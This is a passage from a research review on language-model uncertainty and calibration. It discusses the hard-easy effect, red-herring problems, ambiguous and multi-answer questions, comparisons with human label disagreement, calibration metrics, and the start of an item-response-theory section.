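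Some models may also have memorised the life tables. A language model used to check the answers flagged clear use of specific table values in about 71% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50% of those from GPT-o3. Memory can't explain the whole difference between reasoning and chat models, because the two Claude reasoning models used table values in under 1% of their answers, and their rises of 0.18 and 0.33 are well below those of most chat models. The hard-easy effect also remained among answers that showed no use of the tables, though this left only 35 to 45 questions for each of the three models that used them most.

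### Regression to the mean

Michael and colleagues favour regression to the mean as the explanation but don't test it directly. If a model has little information about its chances on a particular question, its best estimate stays near its average success rate and moves away only as far as that information justifies. Its confidence will then be too high on the hardest questions and too low on the easiest ones, even without any bias towards optimism. Something must pull confidence towards the middle to produce this pattern, because random errors that were too high as often as too low would cancel out in the average for each margin.

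If this pull were the only effect, confidence would be calibrated, perhaps apart from a constant offset. The covariance of confidence with the true chance would then equal the variance of confidence, so the slope (how many points confidence moves for each point of true chance) would equal the square of the correlation between them. The published averages allow a rough check.

| Models | Correlation | Slope predicted (correlation squared) | Slope observed (1 − rise in overconfidence) |
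|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Chat | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

The match is close for both groups, so regression to the mean can explain most of the hard-easy effect in LifeEval. The check is rough because it uses group averages and the observed slopes describe the best possible guess rather than the one each model made.

The statistical account doesn't explain why the chat models' average confidence was 66.5% when their average chance of being right was 52.8%, because a pull towards the true average can't produce that offset. It also doesn't explain why their estimates of those chances were so imprecise when the margin can be read from the question.

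For the reasoning models, the hard-easy effect is fairly harmless. Their confidence ranks these questions almost perfectly (correlation 0.94), and stretching the confidence scale would correct most of the remaining error. But LifeEval tests only one kind of difficulty. Nobody can know when a particular man will die, so a narrower margin raises aleatoric uncertainty for every solver, and the question gives the margin. The test doesn't show whether confidence falls when a question requires a fact the model lacks or a longer chain of reasoning.

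The study's other question sets cover these kinds of difficulty, but they also differ in subject. GPT-4o was more confident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, where it was right 36.0% of the time, than on reading questions from the SAT, a college admission test, where it was right 93.1% of the time. Its average confidence was 85.6% on the puzzles and 79.4% on the reading questions. The same puzzles were easy for GPT-o3, which solved 96.5% of them, but its average confidence was 81.5%, only slightly lower than GPT-4o's.

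Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, made factual questions easier by adding answer options. Models answered 4,326 short questions, first without options and then by choosing between the right answer and three wrong ones. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 35% to 73% and its ECE fell from 0.450 to 0.037. Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 5% to 44% and its ECE fell from 0.810 to 0.361. For all six models tested, ECE fell by about as much as accuracy rose, which is what happens when an overconfident model's confidence hardly changes while its accuracy improves. The lower ECE therefore doesn't show that the models' confidence became more accurate. Answer options also change more than difficulty, because they give the model new information and let it guess.

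All these models date from 2025 or earlier. If the difference between chat and reasoning models in LifeEval reflects progress, newer models should show a weaker hard-easy effect on such questions. The 2026 models in ConfidenceBench still made both kinds of error, but that test did not hold the type of question constant.

### An irrelevant passage in an economics exam

A problem can also become harder without the solver noticing. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) added a red herring, a passage that looks relevant but isn't needed, to 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems. The original problems had a median length of 226 words, and the passages added about 37. Each problem has one verified answer, which the passage doesn't change.

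Every problem came in four forms, with or without the passage and with or without a request to explain the answer. Thirty-eight models answered each form five times, which gave 45,402 scored answers. Since the same models solved the same problems with and without the passage, differences between models or topics can't explain the result.

The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points (standard error 2.7), from 58.7% to about 46%. Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse with it. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by 6.2 points but did not detectably reduce the loss from the passage, and models that reason by default lost about as much accuracy as the others. A language model graded most answers, and a second one agreed with it on 97.6% of a sample. The loss was larger, at 21.0 points, where a fixed rule could grade the answers, so errors by the grading model are unlikely to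 explain the drop.

In separate calls, Akimitsu asked the models to rate each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. The table groups the problems by the rating each model gave the clean version.

| Rating | Right without the passage | Right with it | Loss in points | Loss as share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 | 66.6% | 49.0% | 17.6 | 26% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 67.7% | 53.4% | 14.3 | 21% |
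| 6.6–7.5 | 59.4% | 49.1% | 10.2 | 17% |
| 7.6–9.5 | 38.1% | 32.0% | 6.1 | 16% |

The damage was greatest on the problems that the models rated as easy. In a regression, each extra point of rated difficulty was associated with 1.8 points less damage (standard error 0.7).

Akimitsu points out that this pattern is partly arithmetic, because a model that never solves a problem can't do worse when the passage is added. Such cases made up 42.3% of the group rated hardest but only 14.2% of the group rated easiest. Excluding them, the reduction per rating point falls to 1.35 points and is significant only at the 10% level. Excluding every problem that a model solved less than half the time, it falls to 0.9 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. However, these filters keep problems on which a model did well in the clean version, sometimes by luck, so its results on them would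 tend to drop a little even without the passage. The pattern is also weaker, though still present, in the last column of the table, which measures the loss relative to how much each group could lose. Adding the passage clearly lowers accuracy overall, and it probably does so more on "easy" problems.

The ratings were a poor guide to accuracy even before the passage was added. Their correlation with accuracy on the clean problems was −0.185, and the two groups rated easiest had almost the same accuracy. With the passage, models rated the problems 0.18 points easier on average (standard error 0.10), which narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07). Also, a rating given before solving a problem doesn't measure confidence in an answer, despite the paper's title.

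The repeated answers give more direct evidence about uncertainty. Akimitsu scored consistency as 1 minus a fifth of the number of times a model changed its answer over the five attempts. When the models had to explain their answers, the passage lowered accuracy from 62.2% to 49.1%, but consistency only fell from 0.878 to 0.869. When they didn't have to explain, the passage raised consistency slightly, from 0.860 to 0.867. Agreement between repeated answers would therefore not have identified the harder versions. Among the five models with no reasoning mode, the passage made answers a little more consistent. But Akimitsu set the sampling temperature to zero, which suppresses most random variation in models that obey the setting. Sampling at an ordinary temperature might have revealed more uncertainty.

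In LifeEval the difficulty comes from a number in the question, and in the economics exam it comes from irrelevant passages that mislead a model only if it doesn't recognise them as irrelevant. The two results are compatible if a model's uncertainty reflects the difficulties it detects. Akimitsu did not test people, so although the passages made the problems harder for these models, they might not do so for an economist. The problems are also private, to keep them out of training data, so few outsiders can check that every passage is irrelevant.

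### Questions with several valid answers

Researchers make a question more ambiguous by rewriting it so that it has more answers or gives less information. In *MAQA*, Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024) collected 2,042 questions that each have several right answers, and Tomov and colleagues later built MAQA* from part of this collection. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) used its factual questions to make 539 sets of three questions in *Why Don't You Know?*. The middle row below is based on one of their questions, and the other two rows are invented to match it.

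| Version | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| One valid answer | "Which side fought for the king in the English Civil War?" | Whether the model knows the answer |
| Several valid answers | "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." | The effect of having a choice |
| Missing information | "Which side fought for him in that war?" | The effect of an unclear question |

GPT-5 wrote the versions, and graduate students checked them. The questions with missing information needed the most work, and the students edited 218 of the 592 drafts.

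Goloburda and colleagues tested 16 measures of uncertainty on five models. They scored each measure by its prediction rejection ratio, which shows how much discarding the most uncertain answers first improves the accuracy of the rest. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0. When a question lacked information, the model's answer counted as right only if it asked for clarification. The table shows one measure from each family, averaged over the five models. The third and fourth columns of scores also include the single-answer questions, because a useful measure has to tell unclear questions from clear ones.

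| Measure | One valid answer | Several valid answers | One valid answer + missing information | All three versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Agreement between sampled answers | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 | 0.320 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

All 16 measures did worse on average when the questions had several answers or too little information. Stated confidence ranked second of the 16 on questions with one answer and last on questions with several.

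A question with several valid answers, such as naming a city in France, raises a model's uncertainty even when the model can produce them all. If the model gives each of four equally good answers a probability of 1/4, its chosen answer has a negative log probability of log 4, or 1.39 nats, compared with zero if all the probability were on one answer. Two sampled answers would agree only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues found in three small models that the highest probability fell as the number of right answers grew, while the sum of the top five stayed about the same.

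The averages in the table hide a split between weaker and stronger models. These are the scores for semantic entropy.

| Model | Accuracy, one valid answer | Score, one valid answer | Score, several valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 64.7% | 0.533 | 0.530 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.6% | 0.611 | 0.640 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69.0% | 0.605 | 0.484 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88.5% | 0.743 | 0.237 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.8% | 0.454 | 0.252 |

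The drop was largest for the two strongest models, and the two weakest were hardly affected. Tomov and colleagues saw a similar trend with increasing size in Gemma models, and suggested that larger models vary their answers because they know more of the valid ones. If this is right, the problem will be worse in today's more capable models than in those tested here. The scores for GPT-4.1 are imprecise, though, because it made only 28 errors on the questions with one answer and 44 on those with several.

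The rewriting changed the questions' difficulty as well as the number of valid answers. The three smaller models were 6 to 8 percentage points more accurate on the multiple-answer versions, probably because knowing any one of several facts was enough. The two larger models were 3 to 4 points less accurate. These shifts are too small to explain why Llama 3.3 70B's score fell by two thirds.

Whether a question asks for one answer or all of them can also affect how uncertain a model looks. A model that knows all the renewable energy sources can give the same list every time, but if it has to name one, it may say "wind" and then "solar", which looks like uncertainty even though its knowledge is the same. Yang and colleagues asked models to list every right answer instead of choosing one, and agreement between sampled responses was still a good guide to errors. On factual questions its average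 AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.81 for a separate set of questions with one answer each.

### Questions with missing information

When questions were unclear because information was missing, measured uncertainty did not rise enough to show it. It was generally lower than on questions that the models got wrong. The models tended to settle on one interpretation and assign high probability to the answer that fit it, and they often gave the same answer again when sampled.

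The models almost never asked what the question meant. Llama 3.1 8B did so 3.5% of the time, Qwen 2.5 14B did so 0.7% of the time, and the other three never did. Goloburda and colleagues call this behaviour uninstructed, but they told the models to reply in one short sentence with only the answer and no extra text. A model that followed this instruction closely could not ask for clarification, so the low rates are weak evidence about what these models would do in an ordinary conversation. The uncertainty scores are better evidence, since a model can give a required answer and still assign it a low probability.

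These questions are also more artificial than those with several answers. People seldom ask about "that war" unless the conversation has already made clear which war they mean. An ordinary unclear question usually seems complete to the person who asks it. The study also did not test reasoning models, which might detect the missing information before they answer.

### World ambiguity and model ambiguity

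Low uncertainty about an ambiguous question can accurately reflect what a model has learned. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that has learned both answers may divide its probability between them, but one that has learned only about the 2016 film can answer "Scarlett Johansson" every time. Its certainty doesn't show whether the user meant the older film.

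Tang and colleagues define a question's world ambiguity as the number of valid answers it has, and its model ambiguity as the number of those answers that a particular model has learned. In this example, world ambiguity is always 2, but model ambiguity is 2, 1 or 0, depending on the model. The researchers recommend that a model ask for clarification if it has learned several of the answers, respond directly if it has learned one, and abstain if it has learned none.

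One experiment measured model ambiguity using questions from AmbigQA, for which people had already written out the different readings. It gave a model each clarified version of a question and counted the answers the model reliably got right. More capable models knew more of the valid answers, but even the strongest, GPT-5.5, knew clearly fewer than all of them. The same question can therefore be more ambiguous for a more capable model.

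In practice nobody supplies the list of readings, so Tang and colleagues designed a method, CircleClar, that finds them with the model alone:

1. Ask the model several times for all plausible answers, and pool them.
2. For each answer, have the model rewrite the question so that only this answer fits.
3. Have the model answer the rewritten question several times.
4. Keep the answer if it comes back often enough.

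For the answer "Sterling Holloway", the model might add "in the 1967 film" to the question. If it then names Holloway again, it has probably learned that interpretation of the question. If it names someone else, CircleClar drops the answer. This check removed many false candidates, especially from smaller models.

Tang and colleagues used the number of surviving answers to predict whether a question was ambiguous for the model, and compared it with four existing ambiguity scores. Most of the four did little better than chance, although earlier work had found that such scores could detect world ambiguity. CircleClar did best overall, but it had an advantage because its last two steps resemble the procedure that defined the correct labels. It also doesn't distinguish knowledge from a mistake that the model repeats reliably.

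A more basic problem with the definition, which Tang and colleagues acknowledge, is that it leaves out readings that a model recognises but can't answer. For example, a model may know that there are two films without knowing who voiced the snake in the older one. Its model ambiguity is then 1, so the recommended policy is to answer, even though the model has good reason to ask which film the user means, or at least to mention that there are two.

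### Adding an ambiguity signal to error prediction

If ambiguity distorts uncertainty, then information about ambiguity should make it easier to predict errors from uncertainty. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested this by training two error predictors that take uncertainty measures as input, one for ambiguous questions and one for unambiguous ones. A third predictor estimates the probability that the question is ambiguous, which sets the weight given to each of the other two.

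One example is the question of how many levels the video game *Pac-Man* has. Valid answers include 256, the total, and 21, the number before the difficulty stops rising. A predictor that used semantic entropy alone estimated a 73.8% chance that the model's answer was wrong. A related version of the method, which adjusts the error score for ambiguity, lowered this estimate to 0.0%, and the answer was acceptable. The estimated probability that the question was ambiguous was only 0.53, compared with 0.44 for a question with one answer, the number of lines in a sonnet.

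The table gives prediction rejection ratios for Qwen3 14B's answers. The last column uses the labels in the data instead of the estimated ambiguity.

| Questions and uncertainty measures | No ambiguity signal | Estimated ambiguity | Ambiguity labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| AmbigQA, all six measures | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
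| TriviaQA, iterative prompting | 0.204 | 0.568 | 0.196 |
| TriviaQA, all six measures | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |

The signal helped in every row, and some of the gains are large. But the estimates often worked better than the labels that the third predictor had learned to imitate. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest this is because a probability carries more useful information than a yes-or-no label. The estimates may also contain information about errors that is unrelated to ambiguity. Iterative prompting on TriviaQA provides some evidence for this, since the labels gave no benefit there while the estimates nearly tripled the score. But a language model produced the TriviaQA labels, so errors in them may explain some of the difference.

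The rows with all six measures are the fairest test, because the error predictor already has most of the other information. In those rows, the gain was 0.016 on AmbigQA and 0.008 on TriviaQA, or 0.026 on TriviaQA with the version that adjusts the error score. Staliūnaitė and colleagues chose their settings on the same questions they report results for, which could account for part of these small gains.

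Their third dataset contains yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence. The marking accepted both "yes" and "no" on the ambiguous questions, so no answer to them could be wrong, and the predictor could use the label alone to identify those answers as safe. The labels therefore seem to have a far bigger effect on this dataset, where they raised the score for all six measures from 0.499 to 0.967.

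## Comparisons with human disagreement

The experiments in the previous section sort inputs into a few kinds, such as questions with one valid answer and questions with several. Datasets in which many people labelled each item allow a finer test. If a model's uncertainty reflects ambiguity, it should be higher on items that people disagree about more.

### Datasets with many labels per item

A typical dataset records one label per item, or the majority of about five. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 labels for each of 4,645 items and released them as ChaosNLI. About two thirds of the items pair a context with a statement about it, which people label as definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. The pairs come from the older datasets SNLI, which uses photo captions, and MNLI, which covers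 a broader range of spoken and written text (*SHALA-LLM*, 2026). Nie and colleagues chose pairs on which only three of the five original labels agreed.

One context describes a person gliding under a huge parachute at sunrise. Fifty people accepted the statement that the person is "falling to safety", and fifty chose "neither". Another describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, with the statement that she is listening to music. Three of the five original labellers called this definitely correct, but 93 of the 100 new labellers chose "neither". The new majority label differed from the original for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs.

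Small samples make such changes likely. If 70% of people favour one label and 30% another, a majority of five people chosen at random will pick the less popular label 16% of the time. All five will agree 17% of the time, which hides the disagreement.

For images, the best-known dataset of this kind is CIFAR-10H. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, 2019) asked 2,571 people to sort photographs into ten categories, such as cat, deer and truck. They collected 511,400 judgments of 10,000 photographs, or about 51 for each. They wanted photographs with a low resolution, only 32 by 32 pixels, because people rarely disagree about the category of an object in a sharp picture.

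### Other causes of human disagreement

The low resolution of the images in CIFAR-10H also limits what their labels can show about ambiguity. If a third of people mistake a blurred deer for a horse, the spread of labels mostly measures how hard the photograph is to recognise.

Carelessness also makes human labels disagree. Nie and colleagues made workers pass a test of five easy items before they could label sentence pairs, and about 40% failed. They then hid easy items among the real ones and blocked anyone who got too many wrong. Even so, the remaining workers' accuracy on easy items levelled off at about 92%. If 8% of people mislabel an unambiguous item, its labels still have an entropy of 0.4 bits.

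Vague instructions also cause some of the disagreement between human labellers. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies and found that clarifying vague instructions made people agree more. Labellers also disagree because their viewpoints differ. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, note that labels for hate speech often vary with labellers' social and cultural backgrounds.

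Unanimous labels don't rule out ambiguity. Everyone could choose the same reading of "I saw the man with the telescope", but the sentence would still have two. A 50/50 split is also hard to interpret, because it could come from two groups who are certain of different answers or from people who are all guessing. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated these cases by asking people to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit that an image might show.

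### Correlations between model and human entropy

Mickus and colleagues compared human disagreement on ChaosNLI with the behaviour of two pools of models. One pool contained 24 small language models trained on the same data. The other contained five models from different developers, each with about a billion parameters and each used as the starting point for five classifiers trained on different data. The study used 29 models and 11 indicators of difficulty across ChaosNLI and another dataset, DynaSent. Two indicators measure disagreement among people, four use only the models' outputs, and five also use the majority label as the correct answer.

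The table gives rank correlations with the entropy of people's labels for four of the indicators.

| Indicator | SNLI, small models | SNLI, 1B models | MNLI, small models | MNLI, 1B models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy of outputs | 0.39 | 0.28 | −0.01 | 0.13 |
| Disagreement among models | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Share of models that miss the majority label | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
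| Probability not on the majority label, averaged over training | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

Even the SNLI correlation of 0.39 is modest. Its square is 0.15, so ranking items by model entropy accounts for about 15% of the variation in their ranking by human entropy. On MNLI, the small models' entropy is unrelated to human disagreement.

ChaosNLI probably understates the relationship because it leaves out the pairs on which all five original labellers agreed. Including them would widen the range of human disagreement and could raise the correlations. Mickus and colleagues did not tune each model individually, and they also expect more accurate models to show higher correlations. But a model that can detect ambiguity should also be able to rank disputed items, which these models mostly failed to do.

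### The inverted U

The indicators that use an answer key did better than entropy in most cases. Entropy doesn't depend on which label is right, so it gives the same score to an item that a model reliably gets right and one that it reliably gets wrong.

| Probability on the correct label | Entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.29 bits | Confidently right |
| 0.50 | 1 bit | Undecided |
| 0.05 | 0.29 bits | Confidently wrong |

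Uncertainty rises and then falls, in an inverted U, as items go from those that models reliably get right to those they reliably get wrong. Mickus and colleagues found this pattern when they compared a measure of uncertainty with how early in the network the correct answer appears. Among items that most models got wrong, the relationship between these two kinds of indicator was reversed.

Models fail more often on items that people disagree about. When an SNLI item that most of the small models got wrong is compared with one that most got right, the first has more human disagreement 72% of the time. Some of these failures are confident, so the items have low entropy and are classed as easy even though people are divided over them, which weakens the link between entropy and human disagreement.

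The last row of the correlation table comes from dataset cartography, a method that Swayamdipta and colleagues introduced in 2020. It records the probability that a model gives to an item's label after each pass through the training data. The average of these probabilities shows how easy the item is to learn, and their standard deviation shows how much they fluctuate. Swayamdipta and colleagues call the average "confidence", although the model may favour a different answer from the label. When the average and standard deviation are both low, the label is often wrong.

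In *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024) applied the method to three collections of social media posts that people had labelled for offensive or hateful content. The average probability the models gave the majority label correlated with the share of labellers who chose that label, at 0.37 to 0.45. The models were trained only on majority labels, so they had no direct information about disagreement. A likely explanation is that similar disputed posts end up with different majority labels, so the models can't learn a consistent rule for them.

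Cartography can therefore help find disputed items in a labeled dataset. It can't do this for a new input, because the input has no label whose probability it can track.

### Calibration when people disagree

Disagreement also affects what calibration means. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) starts from the premise that a classifier should count as perfectly calibrated if it predicts exactly how people's labels divide. The usual measure can count such a classifier as miscalibrated because it compares predictions with only the majority label.

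Suppose that for every item in a test set, 60% of people choose label A and 40% choose label B. A classifier that outputs 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B matches the distribution of human labels. It always predicts A, so its accuracy against the majority label is 100%, but its confidence is 0.6, which gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.4. A classifier that gives A a probability of 1 has an ECE of zero, although its output doesn't reflect the disagreement.

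Baan and colleagues propose three measures that compare a model with people directly. EntCE is the entropy of the model's output minus the entropy of people's labels. DistCE is the total variation distance between the model's probabilities and the proportions of people choosing each label, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. Both give a value for each item. RankCS is the share of items on which the model ranks all the labels in the same order as people do. Here are the results for three classifiers on the 60/40 items.

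| Output for A and B | ECE, majority label | ECE, one random person's label | EntCE | RankCS | DistCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.97 bits | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

In the bottom row, the classifier's entropy equals that of people's labels, but it gives the wrong label the highest probability, so comparing entropy isn't enough. The third column shows that the calibration problem comes from using the majority label, not from calibration itself. If we score each answer against the label of one randomly chosen person, the classifier that matches people has an ECE of zero.

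On the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, a classifier that copies people's label shares has an ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa, a language model that Baan and colleagues trained for the task, has a lower ECE of 0.14. Temperature scaling reduces RoBERTa's ECE to 0.03, but its average DistCE falls only from 0.26 to 0.22. After scaling, fewer predictions had very large errors, but fewer also matched people's label shares almost exactly.

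### Evidence that calibrated networks match people

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) take the opposite view in *Capture Human Disagreement Distributions by Calibrated Networks for Natural Language Inference*. They argue that a well-calibrated model has already learned how people disagree, even if trained only on majority labels. If so, researchers could avoid the cost of collecting many labels for each item.

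They tested BERT, an earlier language model, on ChaosNLI. They compared temperature scaling and label smoothing with training on the label shares of five people per item. Label smoothing continues training with targets such as 0.8 for the recorded label and 0.1 for each of the other two. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's probabilities and people's label shares, where zero is a perfect match.

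| Method | SNLI distance | SNLI ECE | MNLI distance | MNLI ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.244 | 0.134 | 0.343 | 0.297 |
| Temperature chosen on other data | 0.227 | 0.109 | 0.290 | 0.226 |
| Temperature chosen on the test items | 0.200 | 0.024 | 0.233 | 0.030 |
| Label smoothing | 0.233 | 0.029 | 0.255 | 0.018 |
| Training on people's label shares | 0.192 | 0.051 | 0.276 | 0.204 |

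Better calibration brought the model closer to people, and on MNLI simple calibration methods could beat training on human label shares. But Wang and colleagues chose the best temperatures using the test items, which they acknowledge isn't fair. All the distances between model and human labels are also far larger than the distance between two groups of 100 people, which Nie and colleagues measured at about 0.06 on SNLI and 0.07 on MNLI. Assigning equal probabilities to all three labels would give a distance of 0.302 on MNLI, smaller than the original model's.

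These gains don't show that the model can identify which items people disagree about. Label smoothing softens the target equally for every item. Since ChaosNLI contains only items that the original labellers disagreed about, lowering confidence everywhere moves most outputs closer to people's labels. On ordinary SNLI and MNLI items, most of which have clear majorities, temperature scaling improved ECE but moved outputs further from people's labels. Wang and colleagues attribute this to having only five labels per item. But we would expect the same result if temperature scaling lowered confidence on items that people agree about.

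The match on SNLI also depends on a coincidence, which is that BERT's accuracy and the average share of people choosing the majority label are both 75% on these items. The 75% share follows from the ECE of 0.25 for the classifier that copies people's shares, because that classifier is always right about the majority label. Calibrating BERT to its accuracy therefore also matches its average confidence to the average majority share. A more accurate model would need higher average confidence to be calibrated, which would put its confidence above that share.

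Matching a model's confidence to its accuracy can move its predictions further from the distribution of human answers. *Mind the Uncertainty in Human Disagreement* (Lan, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) tested the model BEiT3 on questions about pictures, each answered by ten people. Its accuracy was 84%, but the standard scoring counts an answer as fully right if at least three of the ten people gave it, so accuracy can be much higher than the share of people who agree with the answer. The temperature that best matched confidence to accuracy was 0.6, which made the model more confident. ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.039, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human distribution rose from 1.70 to 3.23. A temperature of 2, which made the model less confident, lowered the divergence to 0.65.

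The size of that improvement depends on an odd definition of the human distribution. Lan and colleagues average the confidence of the people who gave each answer, then rescale the averages to add up to one, so the number of people who gave an answer doesn't count. In their example, two of four people answer "blue and gray" and one, who is surer, answers "blue". "Blue" gets 0.36 and "blue and gray" gets 0.27. This definition makes the human distribution flatter than people's actual votes, which favours a high temperature.

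### Training on human label distributions

Training on majority labels may teach models to ignore disagreement, so Mickus and colleagues tested whether training on the full spread of labels helps. They used DynaSent, a dataset in which five people labelled each sentence as positive, negative or neutral. The rank correlation between average model entropy and human entropy rose from 0.127 to 0.140 for the small models and from 0.121 to 0.200 for the billion-parameter models. Both correlations remained far below 1, but five labels per sentence give only a noisy measure of human disagreement, which limits how high any correlation could go.

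The gains are clearer for images. Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of network on CIFAR-10H. On average, replacing each photograph's single label with the share of people who chose each label raised accuracy on other CIFAR-10 photographs from 83.5% to 84.5% and lowered log loss from 0.7 to 0.5. The networks became much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right, so low confidence became a better sign of an error.

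Some of this benefit could come from learning which categories look alike, such as cats and dogs, without any information about individual photographs. Peterson and colleagues tested this by giving every photograph the average label shares of its category. The table shows how well one network, VGG, then predicted people's labels for photographs it was not trained on. Lower values are better.

| Additional training for VGG | Log loss on people's labels |
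|---|---|
| Single correct label | 0.54 |
| Average label shares of the category | 0.42 |
| The photograph's own label shares | 0.34 |
| One person's label, drawn at random | 0.35 |

Category averages account for 0.12 of the 0.20 improvement, and the remaining 0.08 comes from information about individual photographs. Training on single labels drawn from people's answers worked almost as well as training on the full shares, as we would expect with log loss.

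Collecting new labels also corrects mistakes in the old ones, which can raise accuracy by itself. Pavlovic and colleagues controlled for this by comparing training on label shares, the fraction of people who chose each label, with training on the new majority labels. They used handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and synthetic digits designed to be ambiguous, with about six labellers per image. Label shares raised accuracy by one to four percentage points on handwritten digits that people disagreed about. One network's divergence from people's labels also fell from 1.66 to 0.67 on these digits, but barely changed on digits that people agreed about. The network had therefore learned to be less certain specifically about disputed digits, including ones outside its training data.

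Pavlovic and colleagues then used dataset cartography to compare the networks with people's stated uncertainty. For the handwritten digits, the average probability the networks gave the label during training had a rank correlation of −0.62 to −0.71 with the share of people who said they were unsure. With majority labels, it was −0.34 to −0.47. These correlations partly reflect how closely the networks fitted labels they had already seen, because cartography tracks items during training. The synthetic digits came with label shares generated by a model, and one network trained on those shares had a correlation of only −0.09, so softened labels alone don't teach a network what people find unclear.

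### Large language models and the spread of human labels

Large language models usually label text without being trained on the task, so they have no majority labels to fit. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that, in recent work, the spread of their labels partly matches human disagreement, to a degree that varies between models. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) states a more negative conclusion about emotions in its title. It also cites Falk and Lapesa's study of moral judgements, in which complex texts made both people and models more uncertain. A shared cause such as text complexity can make human and model uncertainty correlate even if the model has not learned how people disagree.

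Ni and colleagues asked language models to predict what share of people would label a text as hateful or emotional, or prefer one chatbot response to another. They compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models built from the same base models but given additional training on problems with automatically checked answers. On the items that divided people most, the reasoning models' predictions were closer to people's labels in only 18% of comparisons. Asking chat models to reason step by step improved their predictions in 70% of comparisons. The reasoning models' worse predictions are therefore more likely due to the extra training, which rewards a single correct answer, than to reasoning itself.

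In 95% of comparisons, asking the model for a percentage also gave a better correlation with the variance of people's labels than sampling ten labels and counting them. A model may therefore contain information about disagreement that its sampled answers don't reveal. But the sampling prompt asked for the most likely human label, so a model that followed the instruction would give the majority label every time, even if it had correctly estimated that people were split 60/40.

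Nakamura and colleagues report a closer match between people and models. Thirteen language models and three doctoral students (the researchers themselves) labelled 100 texts from each of the 14 studies. Recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other. Models also disagreed with the students more on texts that divided the students, but this follows from arithmetic, because with two possible labels and a two-to-one split, a model can agree with at most two of the three students.

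The models also disagreed with each other more on those texts, which is better evidence because it doesn't follow from arithmetic alone. Nakamura and colleagues therefore propose using disagreement among models to choose texts for human review. This could save a lot of work, but it would miss disputed texts on which all the models choose the same label. Mickus and colleagues found that their smaller models often agreed overwhelmingly on labels that people disagreed about.

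## Comparisons with difficulty measured across many solvers

Human disagreement shows how much people's answers differ, but not how often they are wrong. To measure difficulty, researchers give questions with known answers to many solvers and count how many fail each one. If a model's uncertainty reflects difficulty, it should be higher on the questions that more solvers fail.

### Failure rates and item response theory

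A failure rate depends on the solvers as well as the question. If half of a strong class fails one question and half of a weak class fails another, the failure rates are equal, but the strong class's question is probably harder. Item response theory (IRT) deals with this by estimating the ability of each solver and the difficulty of each question, or "item", separately. Its simplest version is the Rasch model:

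P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))),

where θ is the solver's ability and β is the item's difficulty. Both are on the same scale, and a solver whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time.

| Solver's ability | Chance of success at difficulty 0 | Chance of success at difficulty 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

The harder item has a failure rate of 50% among solvers with ability 1 and 88% among solvers with ability −1, but its difficulty β is the same for both groups. Researchers fit the model by finding the abilities and difficulties that make the observed right and wrong answers most likely. If groups take different tests, the tests need to share some questions so that the results can be put on the same scale.

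Brazil's national secondary-school exam, ENEM, uses a version with three parameters per item. Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, give it as

P(right answer) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

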